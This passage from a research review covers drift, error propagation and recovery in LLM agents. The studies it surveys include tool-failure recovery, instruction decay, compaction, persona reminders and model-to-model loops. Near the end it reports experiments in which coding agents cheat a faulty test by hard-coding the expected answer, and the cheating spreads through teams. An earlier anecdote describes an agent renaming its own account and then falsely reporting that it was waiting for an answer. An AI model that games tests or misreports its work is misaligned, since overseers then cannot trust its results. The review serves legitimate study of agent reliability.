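In 34 runs, the agents responded to the error, for example by changing their plan or retrying, but no response completely removed it. However, the study includes only failed runs, and a run in which the agents removed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore shows how uncorrected errors carry through a run, but not how often agents correct them. Even the failed runs show signs of successful repair. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin later than the human labellers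 had, the agents had already fixed the mistake that the labellers marked, and a different one caused the failure.

Some of the symptoms may not come from the error. Many of the longer runs ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### Features that help an agent recover

The clearest evidence that feedback helps comes from the ToolMaze benchmark. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as booking a flight or converting a currency, and made selected tools fail. Some faults produced an error message, while others produced correctly formatted output with wrong contents, such as a negative stock count. Some faults disappeared when the agent tried again, and others were permanent.

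An agent counted as having recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or correctly stopped because there was no other route. The table shows average recovery rates when the instructions warned that tools might fail. The second row is the first row minus the reported average gaps.

| Fault | Disappears on retry | Permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong output without an error message | 28% | 18% |

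An error message made a large difference even when the remedy was the same. For a temporary fault, the agent only had to call the tool again, but without a message it first had to notice that something was wrong. The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on tasks with temporary silent faults from 7% to 43%, so failing to check was a large part of the problem. Many of the planted outputs contradicted themselves or broke the laws of physics, and a wrong but believable number would probably be harder to catch.

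These rates can't be compared directly with SciARP's 17.1%, which leaves out faults that the agent corrected immediately. Studies also define recovery differently. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) defines the recovery rate as the share of whole runs that succeed, whereas Zhu and colleagues count a recovery even if the agent later fails the task for another reason.

Recovery in ToolMaze was also best on tasks where another tool, or a short series of tools, could replace the one that failed, and worse on tasks with no alternative. Part of that gap may be due to agents failing to stop, which is the right response to a permanent fault with no alternative. Recovery declined on tasks with more complicated sets of alternatives, but these tasks were also longer, so the alternatives may not be the cause.

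The evidence that reversible steps help is weaker. The contrast between the trading and emergency-room simulations is consistent with the idea, but the two differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reversibility. Going back a step also helps only if the agent does something different the next time. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

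Restoring an agent's state also leaves its effects on other systems in place. Almost none of the 95 runs touched a shared or outside system, but Wang and colleagues describe a separate case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent would have cleared its false belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

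## Conversation length, memory and reminders

The first studies of drift in chatbots measured how long a model keeps following its system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". After the conversation, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question, and had the model answer again. A program scored the answers from 0 to 1. Across 200 of these conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

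Li and colleagues suspected that attention decay causes drift. When a model computes the next token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of the weight stayed almost level within each reply but dropped sharply between rounds. The researchers note that this shows only that decay and drift occur together.

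They also tried increasing the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss on a knowledge test, this worked at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt, though repetition did better late in the conversation. Attention therefore affects how well the model follows its prompt, but extra attention might help even if lost attention didn't cause the drift.

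### Four things that grow together

By round eight, the conversation has more turns and more tokens, the system prompt is further back, and the model has more earlier replies to imitate. To find out which of these matters, an experimenter must change one and hold the others as steady as possible.

| What grows | Control that isolates it |
| --- | --- |
| Number of turns | Divide the same text into more or fewer turns |
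| Number of tokens | Add neutral filler before the instruction |
| Distance from the instruction | Move the instruction without changing the total length |
| Past behaviour to imitate | Replace the model's earlier replies with different ones of equal length |

Most studies put the filler after the instruction, which increases both the token count and the distance between the instruction and the model's reply. Repeating the instruction near the end shortens that distance, but it also gives the model a second copy.

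Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tried to separate the effect of turns from the effect of tokens. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session and received eight formatting rules at turn 2. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report that tested all the rules. In one version of the session, the software also sent the model about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools. Across the models, trials with more tokens had more failures, but the number of turns had no detectable effect after controlling for token count.

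The apparent effect of token count may partly come from the content of the cloud tools, however. Two models also received neutral tool descriptions of similar length, which accounted for 38% of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that content mattered more than length, but the split between them is very uncertain. The cloud tools raised the two models' failure rates by only 13 and 7 percentage points, with standard errors of about 5 and 4.

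Without the extra tools, the share of Mistral Large 3's reports that obeyed a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while every report included a required incident number. Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist is too broad. Bans on the word "however" and on the first person held in at least 90% of reports in all four models with detailed data. One of those models, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke any rule.

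Imitation could explain the contrast in Mistral. Each reply with the incident number gives the model another example to copy, and so does each reply that breaks the rule by using bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that the design can't rule this out and suggests testing models late in a conversation after rewriting all their earlier replies to comply.

### Probing a copy of a real session

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer contexts. They collected 57 working sessions with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI from 29 volunteers. At chosen points, they copied the context, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discarded the copy, so the original session was undisturbed.

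A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer in the usual reserved manner ("I don't have personal preferences") got 3, and an unhedged "Python" got 0. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same character count and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after real work, so it excludes the effects of length and number of turns.

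Ding and colleagues tested 23 models at 12 points of one session, which had 1,242 user messages and 9,643 turns, most of them replies to tool results. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 models. It ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B, excluding Kimi K2.6, whose gap of 1.00 came from a single point. Models from the same company differed widely. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a gap of −0.05, compared with 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On questions with factual answers, such as 7 times 8, 21 of 22 models showed no drift. All 23 models read a transcript written by Claude, so the test doesn't show how any of them would respond to a long history of its own replies.

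The drift often started early and then changed little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one turn and 0.84 after 1,500. Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.04 after five turns and 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, tested with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. The main tests used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, which could hide an effect of growing length. But with the full history, the gap changed by only 0.01 from start to end (95% interval −0.17 to 0.18).

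Unrelated sessions and a shuffled version of the real session had nearly the same effect as the real one. If each personal answer had made the next one more personal, the order and history should have mattered. More likely, any real coding work makes these models less reserved. In the toy rule, c would jump when the work begins and the score would soon settle. The growth factor φ remains unknown because nobody injected a deviation.

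The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the main judge gave an average gap of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but values from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so it is unclear whether this model drifted at all. In tests of newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16, and GPT-6 had 0.01.

A change of manner can cause practical problems. When asked for a single command with no introduction, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real work than after filler. But real history helped models write more accurate tool calls when it belonged to the task they were continuing.

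### What compaction keeps and loses

Coding agents rarely keep their whole history. A model summarizes the session, and the software replaces most of the earlier text with the summary, a process called compaction. The agents in *RECAP* (2026), for example, keep the original task, the summary and the latest step. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine and often done well before the context is full, because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it contains everything relevant.

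The 57 sessions included 169 compactions. On average, the drift gap changed by −0.03, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.02. Ding and colleagues conclude that compaction neither resets nor amplifies drift. However, this test used Sonnet 5, whose average gap was only 0.165, so the interval doesn't rule out compaction removing almost half of it. A small effect would make sense in any case, because if any real coding text makes a model less reserved, a summary of coding work probably does too.

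Compaction can do more damage to instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, on average, about one of three tracked rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent could therefore sound the same after compaction even if it had lost its operator's rule.

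A summary can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that when the summarising model adds its own plan, the agent can't distinguish it from an established fact. If a summary of the support bot's conversation lists "send the refund" as the next step, the bot may pay a customer whose claim nobody has checked.

Forgetting earlier turns doesn't reliably help or hurt. Cutting old turns helped in the running-sum task, where only the last total mattered, but Kaplanski's comparison of memory rules was inconclusive.

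### Which parts of a task suffer

Added text can make a model fail at one part of a task while barely affecting another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3 8B a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the context.

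In 20 runs without extra text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 turns. Mistakes in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% of turns in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise comes from distance, since repeats of codes from 150 or 300 turns earlier could occur only late in a run. Codes repeated after 5 or 40 turns were no harder to recognise in the second half. But the model also mistook more new codes for duplicates, with 1 such error in 3,860 new codes in the first half and 39 in 3,740 in the second, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse.

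Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each message, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. Errors in copying codes and in adding did not clearly change. The block may have disrupted the step from the model's last count to the next one. Total length is a poor explanation for the counting errors, because the block was never stored in the history and made the prompt only about 14% longer at turn 100. Runs without the block later grew far longer than that with no counting errors.

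In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier answers. All 20 runs kept the error, so the deviation in this score stayed at 10 and φ was 1. The model had been instructed to continue from its previous count, however. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two turns.

Reminders also worked when the irrelevant text continued. Over 200 turns, 15 of 20 runs had a counting error without a reminder, 19 with neutral text of the same length, and none with the true count before each message. A single reminder after the first error worked much less reliably. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 4 stayed correct to the end, 4 relapsed after at least five correct turns, 1 relapsed sooner, 5 never recovered, and 1 ended too soon to tell. The experimenter supplied the true count, so a deployed agent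 would need another reliable source, such as a program that counts the records.

Repeating the full rules before every message seemed to do harm. All eight runs made a duplicate-recognition error within 25 turns, and six also lost count.

### What a reminder should contain

Ding and colleagues tried to undo drift by inserting one short exchange just before the test question. The exchange contained a statement that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences and an example of a one-line command. Scores rose to near the maximum in almost every model. To see how much of the increase came from the words, they also tested placebo exchanges with the same structure on Sonnet 5.

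| Inserted text | Average score, 0–3 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder and example command | 2.91 |
| The same instruction, given twice | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and almost half of the improvement, so any brief, orderly exchange makes the model somewhat more reserved. The rest of the improvement depends on the reminder's content, but the reminder more or less contains the answer to a question about the model's favourite language. The reminder also did more than restore the model's usual manner. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after real work, so it hadn't drifted, yet the reminder raised its score to 2.77.

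*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared the content and timing of reminders. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD chatting to a friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 messages from each side. Four judge models rated every block of four messages on an 18-item symptom questionnaire with a maximum of 54 points. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the student's symptoms largely faded.

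Some conversations received reminders after blocks 2, 4 and 6. Others received one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its value in the first block. Each reminder affected only the next reply, and then the software deleted it.

| Content | Timing | Final score | Slowdown in decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 7.6 | |
| "Remember your persona" | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona" | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
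| Full persona description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage, even though those conversations typically received four or five of the same reminders instead of three. The trigger was so sensitive that it didn't reduce the number of reminders, but a better-calibrated one might.

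The specific instructions came from another model, which was given how far each symptom had moved from its starting level. They worked much better than the other reminders, but the 87% figure probably overstates their effect. The instructions targeted the same 18 items that the judges then rated, so they may have improved the ratings without making the model play the student more faithfully in other ways. The researchers also tested specific instructions only with drift-triggered timing.

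### A one-off correction or a new equilibrium

A reminder can lower a drift score by removing some of the current deviation once or by reducing c, the amount each turn adds. If c = 2 and φ = 0.8, the equilibrium level is 10. The table compares a one-off reminder that removes 5 points with a lasting one that reduces c to 1.

| Turns after the reminder | One-off | Lasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
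| 1 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 5.1 |

The one-off reminder looks better for the first two turns and worse from turn 5. Repeating it every five turns makes the score swing between about 2.6 and 7.6, but it rises back toward 10 as soon as the reminders stop. A low average while reminders continue, as in Dongre and colleagues' experiments, therefore fits either explanation.

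To tell a one-off correction from a change in the equilibrium, the experimenter has to stop the reminders and keep scoring reminded and unreminded copies for several half-lives. If the difference between the copies disappears, the effect was one-off. If it lasts, the equilibrium may have moved, but a one-off correction also lasts when φ is 1, as it was for Serval's counter. Injecting a new deviation after the reminder distinguishes these two cases, because the score returns to the new equilibrium if there is one and stays where the injection left it if φ is 1.

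The same injection shows whether the reminder changed φ. Lowering φ from 0.8 to 0.6 and halving c both move the equilibrium from 10 to 5. But three turns after an 8-point injection, 4.1 points remain if φ is still 0.8 and only 1.7 if it has fallen to 0.6.

The effects of Leins and colleagues' fixed reminders seem mostly temporary. With the full persona description, scores differed significantly from those of the unreminded group in blocks 3, 5 and 7, which each followed a reminder, but not in blocks 4 and 6. Temporary effects could also account for much of the 35% slowdown in the decline. At the end, the reminded group scored 5.6 points higher than the unreminded group. If each reminder raised the score by that amount in the next block and had no effect in the block after, a straight line fitted to blocks 2 to 7 would still show a decline about 20% slower than the unreminded group's. The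 last block also followed a reminder, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the final difference would have lasted.

Ding and colleagues left their inserted exchange in the context, so it could keep influencing later answers. Sonnet 5 still scored near the maximum on the personal questions 100 turns later, although restating the session's original goal had lost most of its effect by then. The exchange raised compliance with strict output formats by 12.9 percentage points at first, but by only 3.3 points about 100 turns later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, its half-life would be very roughly 50 turns. Because the later turns came from the recorded session, the test doesn't show what would happen if the model's own corrected replies entered the context.

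## Conversations between models

In most of the experiments so far, the other speaker followed a script or played an assigned part. When two models talk freely, each model's reply becomes the other's input, so a deviation can pass back and forth between them. One model may reduce it while the other amplifies it.

### Two speakers, two factors

Suppose the support bot's customer is also a model, and each responds only to the other's latest message. If the bot's reply deviates by 8, the customer's reply deviates by b × 8, and the bot's next reply by a × b × 8. The growth factor over a full exchange is ab.

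| Customer | a (bot) | b (customer) | ab | Bot's deviation, exchange by exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damps strongly | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4 |
| Damps slightly | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 8, 9.6, 11.5, 13.8 |
| A copy of the bot | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8, 18, 40.5, 91 |

The same bot looks stable with the first customer and unstable with the other two, so a growth factor measured with one partner may not hold for another.

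Real models also read their own earlier replies, which makes growth easier. Suppose each speaker keeps half of its own last deviation and adds 0.6 times the other's latest one. The product ab is 0.36, yet the deviation grows by about 14% per exchange. If the speakers keep shares p and q of their own deviations, deviations grow whenever ab is greater than (1 − p)(1 − q), provided all four numbers are positive and p and q are below 1. In this example, the threshold is 0.25. If the customer's messages were scripted, the bot's deviation would halve each turn. An experiment that replays fixed user messages can therefore show deviations fading in a system where they would grow in live conversations.

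A person can take the customer's place. Ko and Geiping cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who argue that people and chatbots influence each other and that chatbots' outputs shift more easily than people's opinions. Influence in both directions isn't enough to make beliefs escalate. If the chatbot takes on 80% of the user's deviation and the user takes on 30% of the chatbot's, only 24% of the user's original deviation returns through the chatbot. Whether the two reinforce each other depends on these two percentages and on how firmly each side holds to its earlier position.

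### Loops with a single task

The simplest loop gives a model its own last output with the same instruction every time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o mini called the filibuster "a safeguard to prevent" something in its seventh version and "a protection to stop" it in its eighth, and its ninth version was almost identical to the seventh. Under the toy rule, a growth factor of −1 would produce this alternation, turning a deviation of 8 into −8 and back.

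The cycle score is one minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, where a distance of 0 means the texts are identical. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, but other figures suggest that the texts alternated. With a prompt that demanded more varied grammar, the distance was 0.33 between texts two rounds apart and 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

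Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible, since a text is a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase. When each new version also had to differ from the version two steps earlier, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

The two-step cycle persisted at higher temperatures, until the text became nonsense, and under random switching between prompts or between four models. However, the standard procedure drew ten paraphrases each round and passed on the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. Passing on a random paraphrase instead weakened the cycle.

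Wang and colleagues also disturbed the loop by editing 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. The alternation therefore withstands small disturbances, as an attractor should. The test doesn't show whether an edited text returns to the same two versions, because that would require comparing it with an unedited run.

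The instruction can also prevent a loop from settling. Tacheny found that similarity in meaning between consecutive outputs stayed between 0.82 and 0.95 when the model paraphrased a sentence to sound more fluent, but was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 when it summarised and negated the sentence. The instructions largely explain this difference, since one was to keep the meaning and the other was to reverse it. The evidence is also thin, because Tacheny used one small model, one starting sentence about music and apparently one 50-step run per prompt. Tacheny scored meaning while Wang and colleagues scored wording, so a paraphrase loop can look settled in meaning while its wording keeps alternating.

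### Small biases in a long chain

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's text. Six older models rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. The researchers used 20 starting texts, ran each chain five times, and scored toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

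For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a line:

final score = I + s × initial score

The slope s is the growth factor for the whole chain, and I/(1 − s) is the equilibrium level. The paper calls 1 − s the strength of the attractor. If the fading is spread evenly over 50 steps, a strength of 0.8 means only a weak pull at each step, with φ about 0.97 and a half-life of about 22 steps.

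In every combination, the fitted line had an equilibrium that repeated chains would approach, so differences between starting texts faded. But the small bias added at each step accumulated. If that bias is c = 0.01 and φ = 0.97, the equilibrium is 0.33, or 33 times the bias of one step. This accumulation can reverse a comparison between models. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine.

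Attraction was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to nearly zero, and in the task where models continued the text. Strong attraction means that the final score no longer depends on the initial one, but the final texts can still differ. With the two Llama models, positivity scores clustered around two values, so a single fitted equilibrium could fall between them, where there are few texts.

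### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping also had different models debate each other, with one supporting a position on a topic such as zoos or the death penalty and the other opposing it. They compared debates between 17 such pairs (mixed play) with debates between copies of the same model (self-play). To reduce the effect of the topic, they subtracted the topic's average embedding from each reply's embedding.

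| Model | Separation score | Average pull towards partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 0.59 |

The separation score, which is the self-play ratio from the first section, is the squared distance to the nearest rival's endpoints divided by the model's own spread. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the score can't be below 1, because the distance already includes the model's own spread. Two models with identical regions would score 2, and four of the eight models score below 2. In all four cases, the nearest rival is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose endpoints are closer on average to the centre of the other model's region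 than that model's own endpoints are.

The regions therefore overlap more than you would expect from the scores. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points form distinct groups, was only 0.07 in a two-dimensional projection. Random labels would give a lower score, so the models do tend to end up in different places.

Repeated debates ended in similar regions, and so did conversations in which neither agent had to take a side. These results show that endpoints recur, but they do not establish an attractor, because the researchers never disturbed a debate. For five of the eight models, replies on different topics were further apart at the last turn than at the first, so the endpoints did not generally converge either. A suitable test would replace the model on one side for a few turns, bring back the original, and measure whether the difference from an undisturbed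 debate shrinks.

### Who pulls whom

Pull measures how far a model's endpoint in mixed play lies along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's. A pull of 0 means the endpoint hasn't moved towards the partner's, and 1 means it has moved the whole way.

This measure needs a baseline because random variation alone produces some pull. Suppose two models behave identically and don't influence each other. Their two self-play endpoints and the mixed-play endpoint are then three random points from the same region. The mixed-play endpoint is on average as close to one self-play endpoint as to the other, so the average pull is 0.5. If the models normally end up in different places, the baseline is lower but still above zero. Scoring a second self-play debate on the same topic as if it were the mixed one would provide this baseline. Ko and Geiping estimated a baseline for movement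 away from the line, which accounted for 92% of that movement, but they don't report one for pull.

Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 probably does resist its partners. It was pulled the least, even though its endpoints varied more across topics than those of Gemini, Qwen or GPT-4o mini, and more variable endpoints should make a model appear easier to pull. In four of its five pairings, the partner moved towards Haiku clearly more than Haiku moved towards the partner. In the fifth, with Qwen, the two models moved about equally. GPT-4.1 nano seemed to yield the most, but it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

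Ratings by a judge model provide better evidence of influence because they compare each model's behaviour in mixed play with its own in self-play. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.12 for the next model. Its partners also began to do so more. Partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering.

On average, the endpoints of two different models were 24% closer together in mixed play than in self-play, with a range of −1% to 68% across pairs. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, since two speakers in the same debate finish on the same point, which speakers in separate debates may not.

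The debates didn't generally make opinions more extreme. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposition. With assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their positions, while Grok kept its strong position. Agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.28 early in the debates to 0.69 at the end, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a deviation grew in these conversations, it would therefore more likely be towards agreement than conflict.

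### "Spiritual bliss" and what followed

Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's testing. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. The interview *Claude Finds God*, with Bowman and Fish, quotes a typical line: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

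One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other expressed. In the two-speaker example, a factor of only 1.1 on each side would multiply a deviation by 17 over 15 exchanges. This is most likely with two copies of one model, because neither damps what the other amplifies. But the conversation could end the same way without amplification if both copies tend toward the subject from the start. In the toy rule, that would be a large c with a small φ, and only an injection could distinguish between the two explanations.

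Conversations between later Claude models end differently from those between earlier ones. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's later tests, covers 200 conversations per model. Each lasted 30 turns and began with an instruction that the models could act freely.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
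| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

Opus 4's 35% is far below the earlier 90%, perhaps because the two figures measure different things. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but repetitive talk about the conversation itself, rather than in bliss or strings of emoji.

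The set-up was similar for every model, so the different endings must come largely from the models. Haiku 4.5 also commented unusually often on the conversation itself in Ko and Geiping's debates, where it had a definite topic and sometimes a different partner. This is therefore more likely to be a stable habit of the model.

### When an error spreads through a group

In a larger group, an error grows if agents pass it on faster than they drop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the same way as the spread of a disease. In each round, an agent that has adopted a false claim drops it with probability δ, and each agent that reads its messages adopts the claim with probability β. While few agents have adopted the claim, the growth factor for the group is roughly

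growth factor = 1 − δ + βρ

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections feed back into each other. If every agent reads three others, ρ is 3. With β = 0.1, the factor is then 1.1 if δ = 0.2, so the error spreads, and 0.9 if δ = 0.4, so the error dies out. The threshold between spreading and dying out is βρ = δ.

Xie and colleagues planted a single false claim in groups with four kinds of network and fitted the model to its spread.

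| Network | β | δ | Share with the error at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| No centre | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The recovery rates are close to zero, meaning that agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. With so little recovery, nearly any network with feedback is above the threshold. The threshold also misses some failures. In a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier agent, ρ is zero and the formula predicts no growth, but an error can still reach the last agent.

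### Cheating copied from teammates

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of spreading behaviour, with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by breaking the rules and writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

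GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind about 80% of the agents, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In live teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That contrast exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that tempts one agent probably tempts its teammates too, so some of those agents would have cheated anyway. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty.

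Controlled records give a fairer comparison:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat in the record accounted for most of the increase in cheating. Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in the record seems to come mainly from the statement that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it.

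The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, though 84 cases are too few to rule out a true cheating rate of about 3%.

Cheats spread even after they were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. The code of a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, so removing it from the record might work better, which Vaid suggests trying in future work. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when it was presented as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when the same cheat was presented as their own earlier attempt.

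Cheating carried over to new problems mainly through the conversation context. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if its record had been empty.

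To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Most of the initial 11% can't have copied the planted cheater, because its six neighbours made up only about 3% of these agents. Another experiment suggests that they cheated because they saw honest attempts fail. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those shown an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so a planted cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread.

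Warnings helped, especially early on. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents warned that the test was faulty, compared with 30% when they didn't. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on, likewise found that such ideas did not spread to agents who had been explicitly warned about them. In the terms of Xie and colleagues' model, a warning lowers β and an accepted label raises it.

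## Monitoring deployed agents for deviations that persist

In an experiment, researchers can average over hundreds of copies of a conversation, but the operator of a deployed agent sees a single run and has to decide during it whether to step in. The growth factor φ helps with that decision because it determines how much a deviation will grow or fade if the operator waits.

Suppose the harm at each turn is proportional to the drift score. With φ = 0.5, a deviation of 8 does 16 units of harm in total even if nobody acts, and half of that comes on the first turn. If the operator takes ten turns to act, the same deviation does 80 units of harm with φ = 1 and about 208 with φ = 1.2. An operator can therefore log odd replies and read them later if an agent's deviations fade within a turn or two, but needs an alarm during the run if they persist or grow.

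An irreversible action, such as paying a refund, needs a check before it happens, whatever the growth factor.

### An alarm that adds up deviations

Factories have long used an alarm called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to notice when a machine goes slightly out of adjustment. It keeps a running total:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + Z(t) − k)

Here Z(t) is the drift score at turn t, measured in standard deviations above its normal average, and k is an allowance subtracted at every turn. The alarm sounds when the total, W, exceeds a threshold. On ordinary turns Z averages zero, so subtracting k tends to bring W back down.

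The table shows W after a deviation of 2 standard deviations, with k = 0.5, a threshold of 4 and no noise.

| Turn | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
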